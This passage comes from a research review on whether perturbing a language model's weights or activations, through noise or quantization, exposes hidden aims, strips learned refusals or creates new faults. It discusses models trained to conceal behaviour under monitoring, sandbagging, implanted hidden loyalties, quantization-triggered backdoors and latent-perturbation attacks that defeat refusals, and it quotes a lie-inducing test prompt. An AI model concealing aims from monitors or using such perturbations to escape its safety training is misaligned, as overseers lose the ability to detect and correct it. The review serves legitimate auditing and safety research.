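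Specifying which object is meant resolves part of the disagreement. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium that is disposed to melt down, and a fail-safe mechanism that drops boron rods into the pile when radiation rises. The uranium has the disposition, but the whole assembly doesn't. Similarly, a safety-trained model may have no disposition to explain how to make a poison, even if most of its machinery would produce the explanation if the refusal mechanism failed. An engineer can still ask how easily the rods might jam. The equivalent questions for a model are whether the machinery for the harmful behaviour survived safety training, and how small a change would activate it. Experiments can answer these questions even if philosophers disagree about whether the training is a mask.

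A hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, or a separate filter that blocks harmful replies, is a mask even by Johnston's definition. Removing either one does not change the weights, so any behaviour that follows comes from the same model.

The size of the change matters because a researcher who alters enough weights can make any model produce any text. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, propose that an object is disposed to do something if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A steel bar isn't fragile just because some contrived arrangement would break it. By analogy, if only one noise pattern in ten thousand makes a model confess to a plot, the confession is poor evidence of a plot. The analogy is imperfect because Manley and Wasserman consider a single object in different situations, while Mahran (2026),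 in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, treats a noised model as a different agent from the original.

### What the three explanations predict

A revealed disposition is a tendency that the intact model already had but hid, and that a perturbation exposes. If a model has a concealed aim, its damaged copies should pursue that aim even without being asked. The intact model should also pursue it when it has no reason to hide it.

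Lost restraint is the failure of a learned check on a tendency that was never hidden. The usual example of such a tendency is following instructions. A model that has lost its restraint complies whether a user asks for a soup recipe or directions for making a poison, so the harmful purpose comes from the user.

A new fault is behaviour that the perturbation produced and that the intact model had no tendency towards. The term covers both the pot with the grenade and the wire that the electro-fink makes live. The output may be gibberish, but it may also be a fluent sentence that happens to look incriminating.

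| Test | Revealed disposition | Lost restraint | New fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign model with equal damage | Shows the behaviour much less often | Shows it about as often, if it had similar safety training | Shows it about as often |
| Intact model in other conditions | Shows the behaviour when it has no reason to hide it | Complies when a harmful request is well disguised | Does not show it |
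| Unlike perturbations | Bring out the same specific behaviour | Bring out the same fall in refusals | Tend to bring out different behaviours |
| Content of the output | Serves one aim, even unasked | Serves whatever the user asked for | Serves no steady purpose |
| Ordinary errors | Rise less than the behaviour does | Rise less than compliance does | Rise along with the behaviour |
| Growing dose | Behaviour appears early, then breaks down | Compliance appears early, then breaks down | Behaviour grows with general damage |

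These are tendencies, and a model can show more than one of the three at once. For example, a model with added noise might comply with harmful requests it used to refuse and also make new arithmetic mistakes.

A developer deciding only whether a quantized model is safe to release doesn't need to tell a revealed disposition from a new fault. A damaged model that gives out working poison recipes is dangerous whatever the cause. Similarly, Lewis observes that people rightly call HIV a lethal virus, although it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. The cause does matter for any claim about what safety training conceals, and for deciding what to repair. A hidden goal calls for retraining the original model, while a new fault may need only a better rounding method.

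### Comparisons with benign and intact models

The most useful comparison is with an equally damaged benign control, a model that researchers have good reason to think has no hidden aim. Without this control, they can't tell what damage alone does. For example, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that noise sometimes raised test scores even when a model was not holding back.

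The same amount of noise may damage one model more than another. A researcher could therefore adjust the noise for each model until both lose, say, five points on ordinary questions, and then compare how often each one misbehaves. If the suspect model misbehaves far more often, a new fault common to damaged models can't explain the difference.

But a single control may differ from the suspect model by chance. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that repeated runs of reinforcement learning produced similarly capable models that differed widely in how they reported their own failures. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families didn't show such a large spread. Where the spread is large, two benign models with the same training recipe could differ as much as a benign model and a deceptive one. Researchers therefore need several controls from separate training runs,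 which is expensive.

A benign control also can't distinguish lost restraint from a new fault, because the control should misbehave in either case. To tell them apart, researchers can compare the safety-trained model with one that was trained to follow instructions but was never trained to refuse. If the safety-trained model has lost its restraint, it should answer harmful requests much as the other model does, whereas a new fault gives no reason to expect that resemblance.

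Nobody knows in advance whether a given version of a commercial model has a hidden aim, so there may be no control that everyone accepts as benign. Researchers can at least check their methods on model organisms. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it doesn't disclose when asked directly. The success of audits varied greatly with the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. A noise test that works on one sort of implant may therefore miss another, or a tendency that nobody implanted.

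Researchers can also look for the behaviour in the intact model by changing its circumstances instead of its weights. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends rewording a task, reordering the evidence, or changing how urgent or deferential the request sounds, and measuring how the spread of answers shifts. Clymer and colleagues trained a model to sell customer data unless the prompt mentioned close monitoring, so its disposition was visible without any damage to the model. If noise later makes such a model sell data under close monitoring too, the noise has probably revealed that disposition.

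The same comparison helps to identify lost restraint. If the intact model gives poison recipes to users who disguise the request as chemistry homework, whatever it is told about monitoring, its refusals are simply easy to get round. Some prompts, however, produce the behaviour they are meant to detect. A model that plays a murderer when a user asks for a murder story has shown only that it can write one. A test prompt therefore has to let the model choose whether to behave that way.

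A failure to find the behaviour in the intact model is weaker evidence, because a good enough concealer could pass every test. Mahran proves this for hidden abilities. A model that can tell apart at least every pair of inputs its evaluator can has the information it needs to answer as a weaker model would. If it imitates the weaker model exactly, no number of behavioural tests can distinguish the two. Noise may succeed where those tests fail because it changes the model, which is also why its results need a control.

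### Evidence from the damaged copies

Rounding, pruning and activation noise disturb a model in different ways. If all three make a model favour the same company's products, a shared cause in the intact model is more likely than three separate faults that happen to produce the same preference.

A fall in refusals that occurs under every perturbation is much weaker evidence of a hidden disposition, because it would also be expected if refusal were simply fragile. Liu and colleagues suggest that quantization, weight noise, activation noise and hardware faults may each be enough to weaken safety behaviour. Different perturbations can also produce the same behaviour because many kinds of damage cause the same faults, such as endless repetition. Shared behaviour is the strongest evidence when it is specific and benign controls don't show it.

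Coherent output is evidence that a perturbation did more than scramble the model. Hughlings Jackson's argument about the brain seems to apply here. Random damage is unlikely to create the ability to write a detailed plan for embezzlement, so a damaged model that writes one probably had that ability already. But every capable model has it, because base models learn from text such as crime novels and court reports. The plan therefore doesn't show that the model was disposed to embezzle. A fluent confession doesn't show this either, since people have made false admissions under sodium amytal.

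Choices that serve one end across unrelated tasks are better evidence of a hidden disposition. Suppose a noised model sells customer data in one task, overcharges a client in another and recommends an overpriced supplier that pays it commission in a third, though no prompt mentions profit. A hidden aim of making money would explain all three choices, but lost restraint would not, because nobody asked the model to make them. Researchers should name the aim before they look for it, since anyone who reads thousands of a damaged model's answers can find some pattern in them.

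Researchers should also count harmless mistakes, or they may mistake a general loss of control for a bias towards harm, as could happen with the drinkers' errors in the weapon task. Suppose each question in a test has one honest answer, one that amounts to theft and two that are merely incompetent, and that a noised model gets 90 questions wrong. If it chose among the wrong answers at random, about 30 of its mistakes would be thefts, so 60 thefts would need explaining. But the model might choose theft more often simply because that answer is listed first, or because it uses words that the model is more likely to produce for some other reason. The share of thefts among a damaged benign model's mistakes is therefore a better baseline than one in three.

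Varying the amount of damage can help to tell a revealed disposition from a new fault. If noise reveals an existing disposition, the behaviour should appear while the model is still competent and then break down as the damage grows. A new fault should usually become more common as general errors do.

Noise tests for sandbagging look for this early rise, which Mahran derives from explicit assumptions about concealment. To conceal, the model has to detect a trigger, such as an instruction to underperform, and its weights have to link that trigger to the concealing reply. Mahran assumes that parts of a computation fail sooner when a smaller share of the input or weights carries them, or when they need more layers of processing. Mahran also assumes that the trigger takes up only a small share of the input, and the link only a small share of the weights. Once noise disrupts either the trigger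 or the link, the model replies as a version without the concealment would at the same noise level.

If the task needs many layers of processing, it may fail before the concealment does, and noise will reveal little or nothing. A rise at low noise levels also doesn't show whether the noise exposed a hidden aim or weakened the model's restraint, because noise can disrupt a refusal mechanism as easily as a concealment mechanism. To isolate the effect of the noise level, researchers would scale up one fixed noise pattern, since drawing a new pattern at each level would mix the effect of more noise with the effect of different noise.

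Mahran also predicts that the noised model's replies will match the unconcealed ones item by item, and notes that Tice and colleagues didn't test this. In a hypothetical example, an intact model sells customer data in 50 of 100 scenarios when it believes nobody is watching, and in none when it believes someone is. A noised copy sells in 50 of the same scenarios under monitoring. If the noise made it choose at random, about 25 of those 50 would be scenarios where the intact model sold when unwatched. If the noise removed the concealment and did little else, nearly all 50 would be. An overlap of 35 would be harder to interpret, since some scenarios may make any model more likely to sell. The test also requires knowing how the intact model behaves when it isn't concealing anything, which is easy to arrange for a model organism but may be impossible for a model whose triggers nobody knows.

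### How much is one incriminating answer worth?

Bayes' theorem shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of the models in some group have a hidden goal. Researchers add noise to one model from the group and ask about its aims, and it gives an incriminating answer. With this much noise, models with a hidden goal give such an answer 8% of the time, and models without one give it 6% of the time. Without added noise, models that have no hidden goal give it 0.5% of the time.

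Out of 1,000 noised models, 100 have a hidden goal and 8 of those give the answer. The other 900 have no hidden goal, but 54 of them give it too. The probability that a model giving the answer has a hidden goal is therefore

(0.08 × 0.10) / (0.08 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90) = 8/62, or about 13%.

The answer has raised the probability from 10% to 13%. A researcher who wrongly compares the noised model with undamaged ones would use 0.5% in place of 6% and get

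(0.08 × 0.10) / (0.08 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 0.90) = 8/12.5, or 64%.

The model's answer is the same in both calculations. The second calculation assumes that this answer is still rare among innocent models, even though noise makes it twelve times as common. It therefore counts an effect of the noise as evidence of a hidden goal.

Collecting more answers from one damaged copy may add little evidence, because the answers aren't independent. Ten independent incriminating answers would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 66%. But suppose 6% of noise patterns make an innocent model give the incriminating answer every time, 8% do the same to a model with a hidden goal, and in both cases the other patterns never do. The first such answer from a copy raises the probability to 13%, and the next nine leave it there because they are certain whether or not the model has a hidden goal.

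Drawing a new noise pattern for each answer removes that problem, but all the copies still come from one original model. If that model has no hidden goal but its training happened to make it unusually prone to such answers, every copy will inherit the tendency. The 6% is also only an average over benign models. If the rate for benign models trained like this one were 9%, a single incriminating answer would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 9%.

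## What happens to safety behaviour when a model is quantized?

Researchers who study quantized models have mostly measured refusal rates. The reported changes range from a fall of 68 percentage points to a slight rise, and the rounding method seems to matter at least as much as the number of bits.

### What the rounding is meant to preserve

The simplest method moves every weight *w* to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid:

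*Q*(*w*) = *s* · round((*w* − *z*)/*s*) + *z*

Here *s* is the distance between grid values and *z* shifts the whole grid. More careful methods accept a worse match for individual weights if the output of each layer stays closer to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, describe the usual target as the reconstruction error,

‖*WX* − *Q*(*W*)*Q*(*X*)‖²

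where *W* holds the layer's weights and *X* the signals that reach it while the model reads a sample of calibration text. Methods that round only the weights leave *X* as it is.

The earlier row of weights, (0.82, −0.31, 0.07, 1.46), gave outputs of 2.04 for the signals (1, 1, 1, 1) and 0.05 for (1, −2, 1, −1). Rounding each weight to the nearest step of 0.5 changed these outputs to 2.00 and 0.50. The alternative (1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 1.0) moves two weights to a more distant step, but its outputs are 2.00 and 0.00. A method that measured the error on both sets of signals would therefore choose the alternative. If the calibration text produced only the first set, the method would not favour either rounding, because both give 2.00.

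GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights to offset the rounding error so far. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Both methods rely on calibration text. GGUF supports quantization levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the number is roughly the bits per weight. The mixed levels store some parts of the model at higher precision than others.

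None of these methods has a separate target for refusals. Wee and colleagues calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contains few harmful requests. A refusal can also depend on a single word. Suppose the intact model has a 52% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with "I can't" and a 48% chance of opening with "Sure", and the software always picks the likelier opening. If quantization moves three percentage points from "I can't" to "Sure", the model switches from always refusing that request to always complying, but an average over thousands of words of ordinary text hardly changes.

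Even before quantization, one version of a model can predict text more accurately than another and still be less safe. In Wee and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B predicted Wikipedia text better than the chat version, with a perplexity of 6.14 against 7.23 (lower is better), but scored worse on the safety test SafetyBench, at 50.3 against 62.6. They then rounded the chat model's weights and activations to four bits. The best standard method gave a perplexity of 8.29 and a safety score of 57.5. A method that also penalised resemblance to the base model had a slightly worse perplexity, 8.41, but a better safety score, 60.1.

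However, SafetyBench doesn't measure refusals, because it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, which a model can answer well without refusing anything. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed. It scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, the same as the intact model, but human raters judged 37% of its answers to open questions unsafe, compared with 7% for the intact model.

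### Refusals lost while the text stays good

Kadadekar asked whether a developer could skip the safety tests for a quantized model that still wrote well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six models with up to about seven billion weights: two from the Llama 3.2 family, two from Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's phi-2. Each combination received 735 quality prompts, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts. A quantized model counted as a hidden danger if its text quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten.

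Nine combinations met this definition, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

| Format | Checkpoints | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by judge model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
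| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number of bits can't explain this pattern, because Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store most weights in about four bits. Q4_K_M keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, which may protect refusals. Kadadekar also used different software, running the GGUF files through llama.cpp and the others through AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. Programs can put different formatting around a user's request before the model reads it, and a chat model may refuse less when the formatting is unfamiliar. Part of the gap could therefore come from the software rather than the rounding.

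Text quality was not a reliable guide to safety. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the two rose and fell together in some models but moved in opposite directions in others.

Kadadekar also found an easily measured warning sign in the wording of refusals. An intact model tends to refuse in a few stock phrases. The study's Refusal Template Stability Index measures how far quantization changes four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of distinct openings per refusal, how evenly refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length. The index rescales each change to lie between 0 and 1, weights it by how closely that feature tracked the loss of refusals, and adds up the four results.

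In the GPTQ version of the smallest Llama model, the share of refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 34 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, giving an index of 0.43. A threshold of 0.10 flagged all ten dangerous checkpoints and put 23 of the 45 quantized ones in a low-risk group. The number of distinct openings per refusal alone caught nine of the ten. These results probably overstate how well the measures work, because Kadadekar chose the features and the threshold using the same 45 checkpoints. Recalculating the index's weights with each checkpoint left out in turn did not change the outcome, but nobody has yet shown that the index works on other models.

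The change in wording also hints at what quantization damaged. As the dangerous checkpoints refused less often, their refusals tended to lose the standard opening and become longer and more varied. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

Measurements inside the models were less informative. In every AWQ and GPTQ checkpoint, including those whose refusals collapsed, the direction of internal activity that accompanies refusal had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, where 1 means an identical direction. The signal might still have weakened, since cosine similarity ignores strength, or later layers might have stopped responding to it. Kadadekar also found that neurons which reacted very differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This was equally true of checkpoints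 that kept refusing, so it doesn't explain why the others stopped.

### How far the large falls can be trusted

A judge model's labels give smaller falls than the headline figures. The 68-point fall was in a GPTQ checkpoint, but by the judge's labels, no GPTQ checkpoint changed by more than 51 points. No change at the Q3_K_S level exceeded 8.2 points by those labels, so the hidden danger there would not meet the ten-point threshold. Automatic phrase matching and the judge also differed by 65 points on one version of Mistral 7B, and no human graded the answers.

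Some of the models had little safety training. Microsoft released phi-2 without preference training, so any tendency to refuse presumably came from the text it was trained on. Its GPTQ version refused 55 points less often. This shows that quantization can reduce refusals, but it can't show what safety training conceals. Mistral 7B accounts for three of the ten cases, and Kharinaev and colleagues describe an instruction-following version of that model as unaligned.

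The strongest evidence comes from the two Llama 3.2 models. The refusal rate of the 1-billion-parameter model fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, while that of the 3-billion-parameter model fell by 23 and 21. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a much larger model would lose as much.

Both four-bit versions of the smallest Llama model scored about eight points higher than the unrounded model on BERTScore, which measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model more capable. It more plausibly changed the length or style of the model's answers, in which case the score is weak evidence that quality held.

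### Smaller changes in other models

Earlier research found milder effects. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that Junyuan Hong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that quantization was generally safer than pruning, and that Llama 2 models at four bits or more kept or improved their fairness scores. Kumar and colleagues found that same year that moderate quantization could make a model harder to jailbreak, while excessive quantization made it easier.

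The newer study's own tests on three models with seven or eight billion weights are also fairly reassuring in English. On two sets of harmful requests, AWQ and GPTQ raised the attack success rate by less than three points. Safety fell more in other languages. Under GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83% to 79% in English, but from 32% to 15% in Arabic and from 15% to 7% in Korean. Some of the answers that no longer counted as safe may have been nonsense rather than harmful. Still, quantization did more damage in the two languages where the model was already much less safe.

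The same study shows that automatic scores can be badly misleading. After quantization with another method, SmoothQuant, Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the evaluators recorded an attack success rate of 100%.

Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this problem by having five linguists sort answers into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and erroneous. The linguists judged 7.4% of answers from the intact Llama 3.1 8B unsafe, and 7.8% from a four-bit version made with a method called QUIK. No method was safest for every model. According to a judge model's labels, QUIK preserved safety best among the four-bit methods for Llama and worst for Mistral 7B, where the share of safe answers fell from 85% to 76%. With AWQ, another quantization method, Mistral's share fell by less than two percentage points.

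*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights on 313 harmful prompts. Other developers had altered two of the models to be safer or less safe. In the other four, rounding the weights to a four-bit format called NF4 raised the refusal rate by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and the share of harmful answers did not rise in any of them.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested whether the models recognised danger. They decoded words from each model's internal activity just before its reply began and counted those related to risk or illegality. In three of the four ordinary models, a harmful prompt produced more such words than a harmless but alarming-sounding one about 97% of the time, and quantizing the models to four bits changed this by less than one percentage point. In the smallest model, quantization lowered the figure from about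 90% to 85%, but the model refused slightly more often.

They nevertheless conclude that greater compliance is the main weakness of quantized models. The models' answers don't support that conclusion. It is based on a count of compliance-related words inside the models, and some of those words also occur in polite refusals.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but rounding may not be the main cause. The intact Llama 2 7B chat model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests. When it was quantized with a method that also retrains the model, using only harmless conversations, the rate rose to 16.9% at four bits and 15.1% at eight. Eight bits allow 16 times as many levels as four, so the eight-bit model should have done far better if rounding were responsible. Retraining on harmless examples can weaken refusals by itself, and it probably did so here.

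Chen and colleagues tested AWQ, which involves no retraining, with an attack that varies how the software samples each word. Under that attack, the intact model gave harmful answers 29.8% of the time and the four-bit version did so 42.4% of the time, a rise of about 13 points. The eight-bit version reached 39.1%, which is surprisingly high for such fine rounding.

### Truthfulness, and evidence from larger models

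The models in these refusal tests have at most nine billion weights. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested models with up to 72 billion, but measured truthfulness rather than refusals. The intact Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled 98.0% of simple statements as true or false, compared with 97.6% for its four-bit AWQ version and 97.2% for a two-bit version. The 8-billion-weight model fell from 97.2% to 95.1% at four bits, and to 85.1% or 68.5% at two bits, depending on the method. Larger models may therefore tolerate rounding better, but a model that loses little accuracy on facts could still lose many of its refusals.

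Fu and colleagues also told the models to lie, for example with the instruction "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." Such prompts often led both the quantized and the intact models to give false answers, so this is not an effect of quantization. The behaviour is closer to obedience, since the prompts asked for false answers.

They then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activity, and tested it on topics it had not seen. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was nearly perfect whether the prompt called for honesty or lies, and whether the model was unquantized or quantized to four bits. So the information needed for a true answer was still there when the model gave a false one. A classifier can't show that the model used that information, but this result does rule out that quantization caused the false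 answers by erasing the facts.

### Models that learned to refuse at low precision

Many newer large models already have low-precision weights during safety training, rather than being rounded afterwards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models post-trained with over 90% of their weights stored at 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI taught them to refuse during the same stage. Kimi also used four-bit weights to post-train K2 Thinking, and reports all the model's benchmark results at that precision.

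*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how such training works. The developer keeps a precise master copy of the weights. At each training step, the software rounds a copy of the relevant weights to four bits, calculates a correction that would improve the output, and applies it to the master copy as if the rounding had not happened. In reinforcement learning, the model uses the four-bit weights to generate the answers that are rewarded. If the reward covers refusals, training would not reward a refusal that the model gives only at full precision.

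Chen and colleagues' poor results for retraining during quantization don't apply to these models. They retrained their models after safety training, on data with no examples of refusing, whereas OpenAI taught refusals when the weights were already in low precision. The four-bit version of such a model is the unperturbed one, so comparing it with a full-precision copy would not show what quantization had removed. Rounding it further, say to two bits, would still perturb it.

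### Which explanation fits

The refusal tests mostly suggest lost restraint, since the harmful purpose in them always comes from the user. A model can often be made to comply without any change to its weights, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama 2 by varying only how the software sampled words. In the Llama 3.2 models, refusals fell sharply while the text stayed fluent, whereas general damage would have made the text less fluent too.

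Coarser rounding also creates new faults. When Kharinaev and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 8B to two bits with a method called QUIP#, unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, but gibberish and repetition rose almost as much, from 0.7% to 6.3%. In the copy without the ability to refuse, unsafe answers rose by 30 points and such errors by less than one point. The two-bit model's failures don't resemble this nearly pure loss of restraint. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of the smallest Qwen model Kadadekar tested also lost both text quality and safety.

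In the GGUF results, refusals barely changed from eight bits down to about four, and the larger changes came only at the coarsest levels. These results count against the idea that refusal is always the first behaviour to fail, because milder rounding should then have damaged it too. Whether refusals fail early seems to depend on the particular model and quantization method, or on the software that runs the model.

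According to Kadadekar, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can be built to behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. But someone has to choose the weights for that purpose, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Most of these experiments would have missed a hidden aim, because they gave the models no opportunity to do unrequested harm. A better test would be to quantize both the data-selling model that Clymer and colleagues trained and its benign twin, then check whether only the data-selling model began to sell data under close monitoring.

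## Does random noise weaken safety training more than ability?

Rounding produces one fixed set of errors, so a loss of refusals may depend on where those errors happen to fall. Researchers can redraw random noise, which makes it a better test of the idea that safety training is a thin cover over a harmful model. If it is, slight noise should remove refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. If safety training is as sturdy as the rest of the model, refusals and abilities should fail at about the same level of noise.

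### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, ran such a test on four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They moved each model's weights θ along a random direction *d* and measured safety at each distance α:

*f*(α) = *S*(θ + α*d̂*)

Here *S* is the attack success rate, and *d̂* is the random direction after rescaling. The rescaling gives each layer *i* noise in proportion to the size of its own weights:

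*d̂ᵢ* = (*dᵢ* / ‖*dᵢ*‖) · ‖θ*ᵢ*‖

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. At α = 0.1, every layer receives noise a tenth as large as its weights. (The noise in the earlier row of four weights had an α of about 0.09.) Without this scaling, the same noise could overwhelm a layer with small weights and barely affect one with large weights.

Each perturbed copy received 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed flat close to the original weights, then rose almost in a single step further out. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin because the graph looks like a bowl with a flat bottom and steep sides. Ability, which they measured in Llama 2 7B with questions on algebra, history and foreign policy, changed gradually,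 and the algebra score had a peak at α = 0.2.

The first small disturbances did not weaken safety, which counts against the simplest version of the thin-cover idea. The sharp drop that followed seems to support a weaker version, in which safety survives for a while and then collapses before ability does. But this holds only if the replies after the drop actually help with harmful requests.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message, as well as on the weights. Peng and colleagues score each model by averaging 100 minus the attack success rate for α between −0.5 and 0.5. For one version of Mistral 7B, this score fell from 74 to 21 when they removed a system prompt telling the model to behave well, so much of its apparent robustness came from that prompt.

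### Is the collapse real compliance?

The phrase list would have counted gibberish as compliance, and some of the copies produced gibberish. At α = 0.5 and −0.5, Llama 2 7B gave strings of unconnected words both when asked to do a simple sum and when asked for a tutorial on computer viruses.

Peng and colleagues found that the basin kept its shape when they replaced the phrase list with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They also found that Llama 2's perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction, by which point the attack success rate was already high. They conclude that the model still produces fluent text when it stops refusing.

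The printed samples partly support that conclusion. At α = −0.25, the model got the sum right and began the virus tutorial in fluent English, but its first step was to identify the needs of the person or organisation "you are trying to help", which poses little danger. At α = 0.25, the model refused the tutorial but got the sum wrong. In this one example, whether the refusal or the arithmetic failed first depended on the sign of α.

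Liu and colleagues provide a better test because they scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways and measured its ability at the same time. They added noise to either the weights or the activations, with the activation noise ranging from 5% to 12% of the activations' spread. They measured ability as the average score on 11 standard tests and used the HarmBench classifier to judge whether an answer carried out the harmful request.

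| Noise | Ability | Harmful (HarmBench classifier) | Unsafe (Llama Guard 3) | No refusal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Activations, 5% | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activations, 8% | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activations, 10% | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activations, 12% | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| Weights, weakest | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
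| Weights, strongest | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

The three scores rise together at first but diverge at the heaviest activation noise. Between 10% and 12% noise, the share of answers without a refusal jumped by 24 points, while the share that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful fell slightly, so much of the extra "compliance" was probably broken text. Llama Guard 3's score made the same jump as the phrase-match score, which weakens Peng and colleagues' first check because it relied on an earlier version of that classifier. The scores also disagreed in an extreme case from Liu and colleagues, who rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B to four bits. This ruined the model (its perplexity rose from 7.6 to over 3,000). None of its answers began with a refusal, and Llama Guard 3 labeled 72% of them unsafe, but the HarmBench classifier labeled none harmful.

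Safety, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, fell at almost the same rate as ability. As activation noise rose to 5%, 8% and 10%, the share of harmless answers dropped by 4%, 11% and 17% of its original value, and the ability score dropped by 4%, 11% and 16%. These figures understate the loss of ability, because a model can get many answers right on such tests by guessing. The ruined Qwen model still scored 31%. If that is treated as the score for guessing, Llama had lost about 30% of its ability at 10% noise. The strongest weight noise also reduced ability more than safety.

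Qwen2-7B fits the thin-cover prediction even less well. Activation noise of 10% lowered its ability score from 68.4% to 63.2%, but its rate of harmful answers stayed at about 30%.

Rounding a model's weights, or quantization, seems to affect safety differently from random noise. When Liu and colleagues stored only Llama's weights at four bits, its ability score was 65.3%, close to the 64.9% it had under the weakest weight noise. But rounding roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers to 21.0%, compared with 14.7% under noise, and the other two scores show the same pattern. In Qwen2-7B, the same rounding did not increase harmful answers. Random noise therefore can't stand in for quantization in a safety test, even when both reduce ability by the same amount.

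### Abilities have basins too

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that safety appeared to have a basin and ability did not mostly because of how each was measured. They say Peng and colleagues scored ability by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which changes smoothly, but scored refusal as yes or no. If safety had a basin and ability did not, that would suggest the model stores them in different ways.

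A yes-or-no score doesn't show damage until the damage changes which answer is likelier, as in the earlier example of a reply that flips from "I can't" to "Sure". If many questions flip at similar noise levels, the average score drops sharply.

Chen and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a Mistral model of about the same size write out answers to tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. When they scored the answers as right or wrong, every ability had a basin. They doubt that the threshold is the whole explanation, because noised models inside a basin often worded an answer differently and still got it right.

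With comparable scores, the safety basin in Llama and Qwen was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower than either. Qwen's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight, and to zero at 0.006. Safety was clearly more fragile than general knowledge only in Mistral, so the thin-cover prediction holds in one of the three models.

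Each published curve follows only one of the enormous number of random directions in a model with seven billion weights, so Chen and colleagues sampled many directions and estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen's safety score unchanged. However, they give a noise level of 0.01 for that test, and the same model's coding score had already reached zero at a lower level. One of the two scales is probably a misprint, so the estimate is better evidence that the basin exists than that it has any particular width.

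### Heavier noise in the activations

Some experiments with activation noise appear to contradict this. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz reported in 2025 that adding Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models raised harmful output by up to 27% but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. They also reported that deeper safety training gave no extra protection. With a 27% increase, a model that gave harmful answers to 10% of requests would now give them to about 13% if the increase is relative, or 37% if it is in percentage points.

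Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report far larger effects in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They ran 100 AdvBench prompts, adding noise to one layer at a time at every token. A judge model scored the replies, with instructions to treat nonsense as safe. The attack succeeded on 96% of the prompts against the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and on 89% against that of Qwen2.5 7B.

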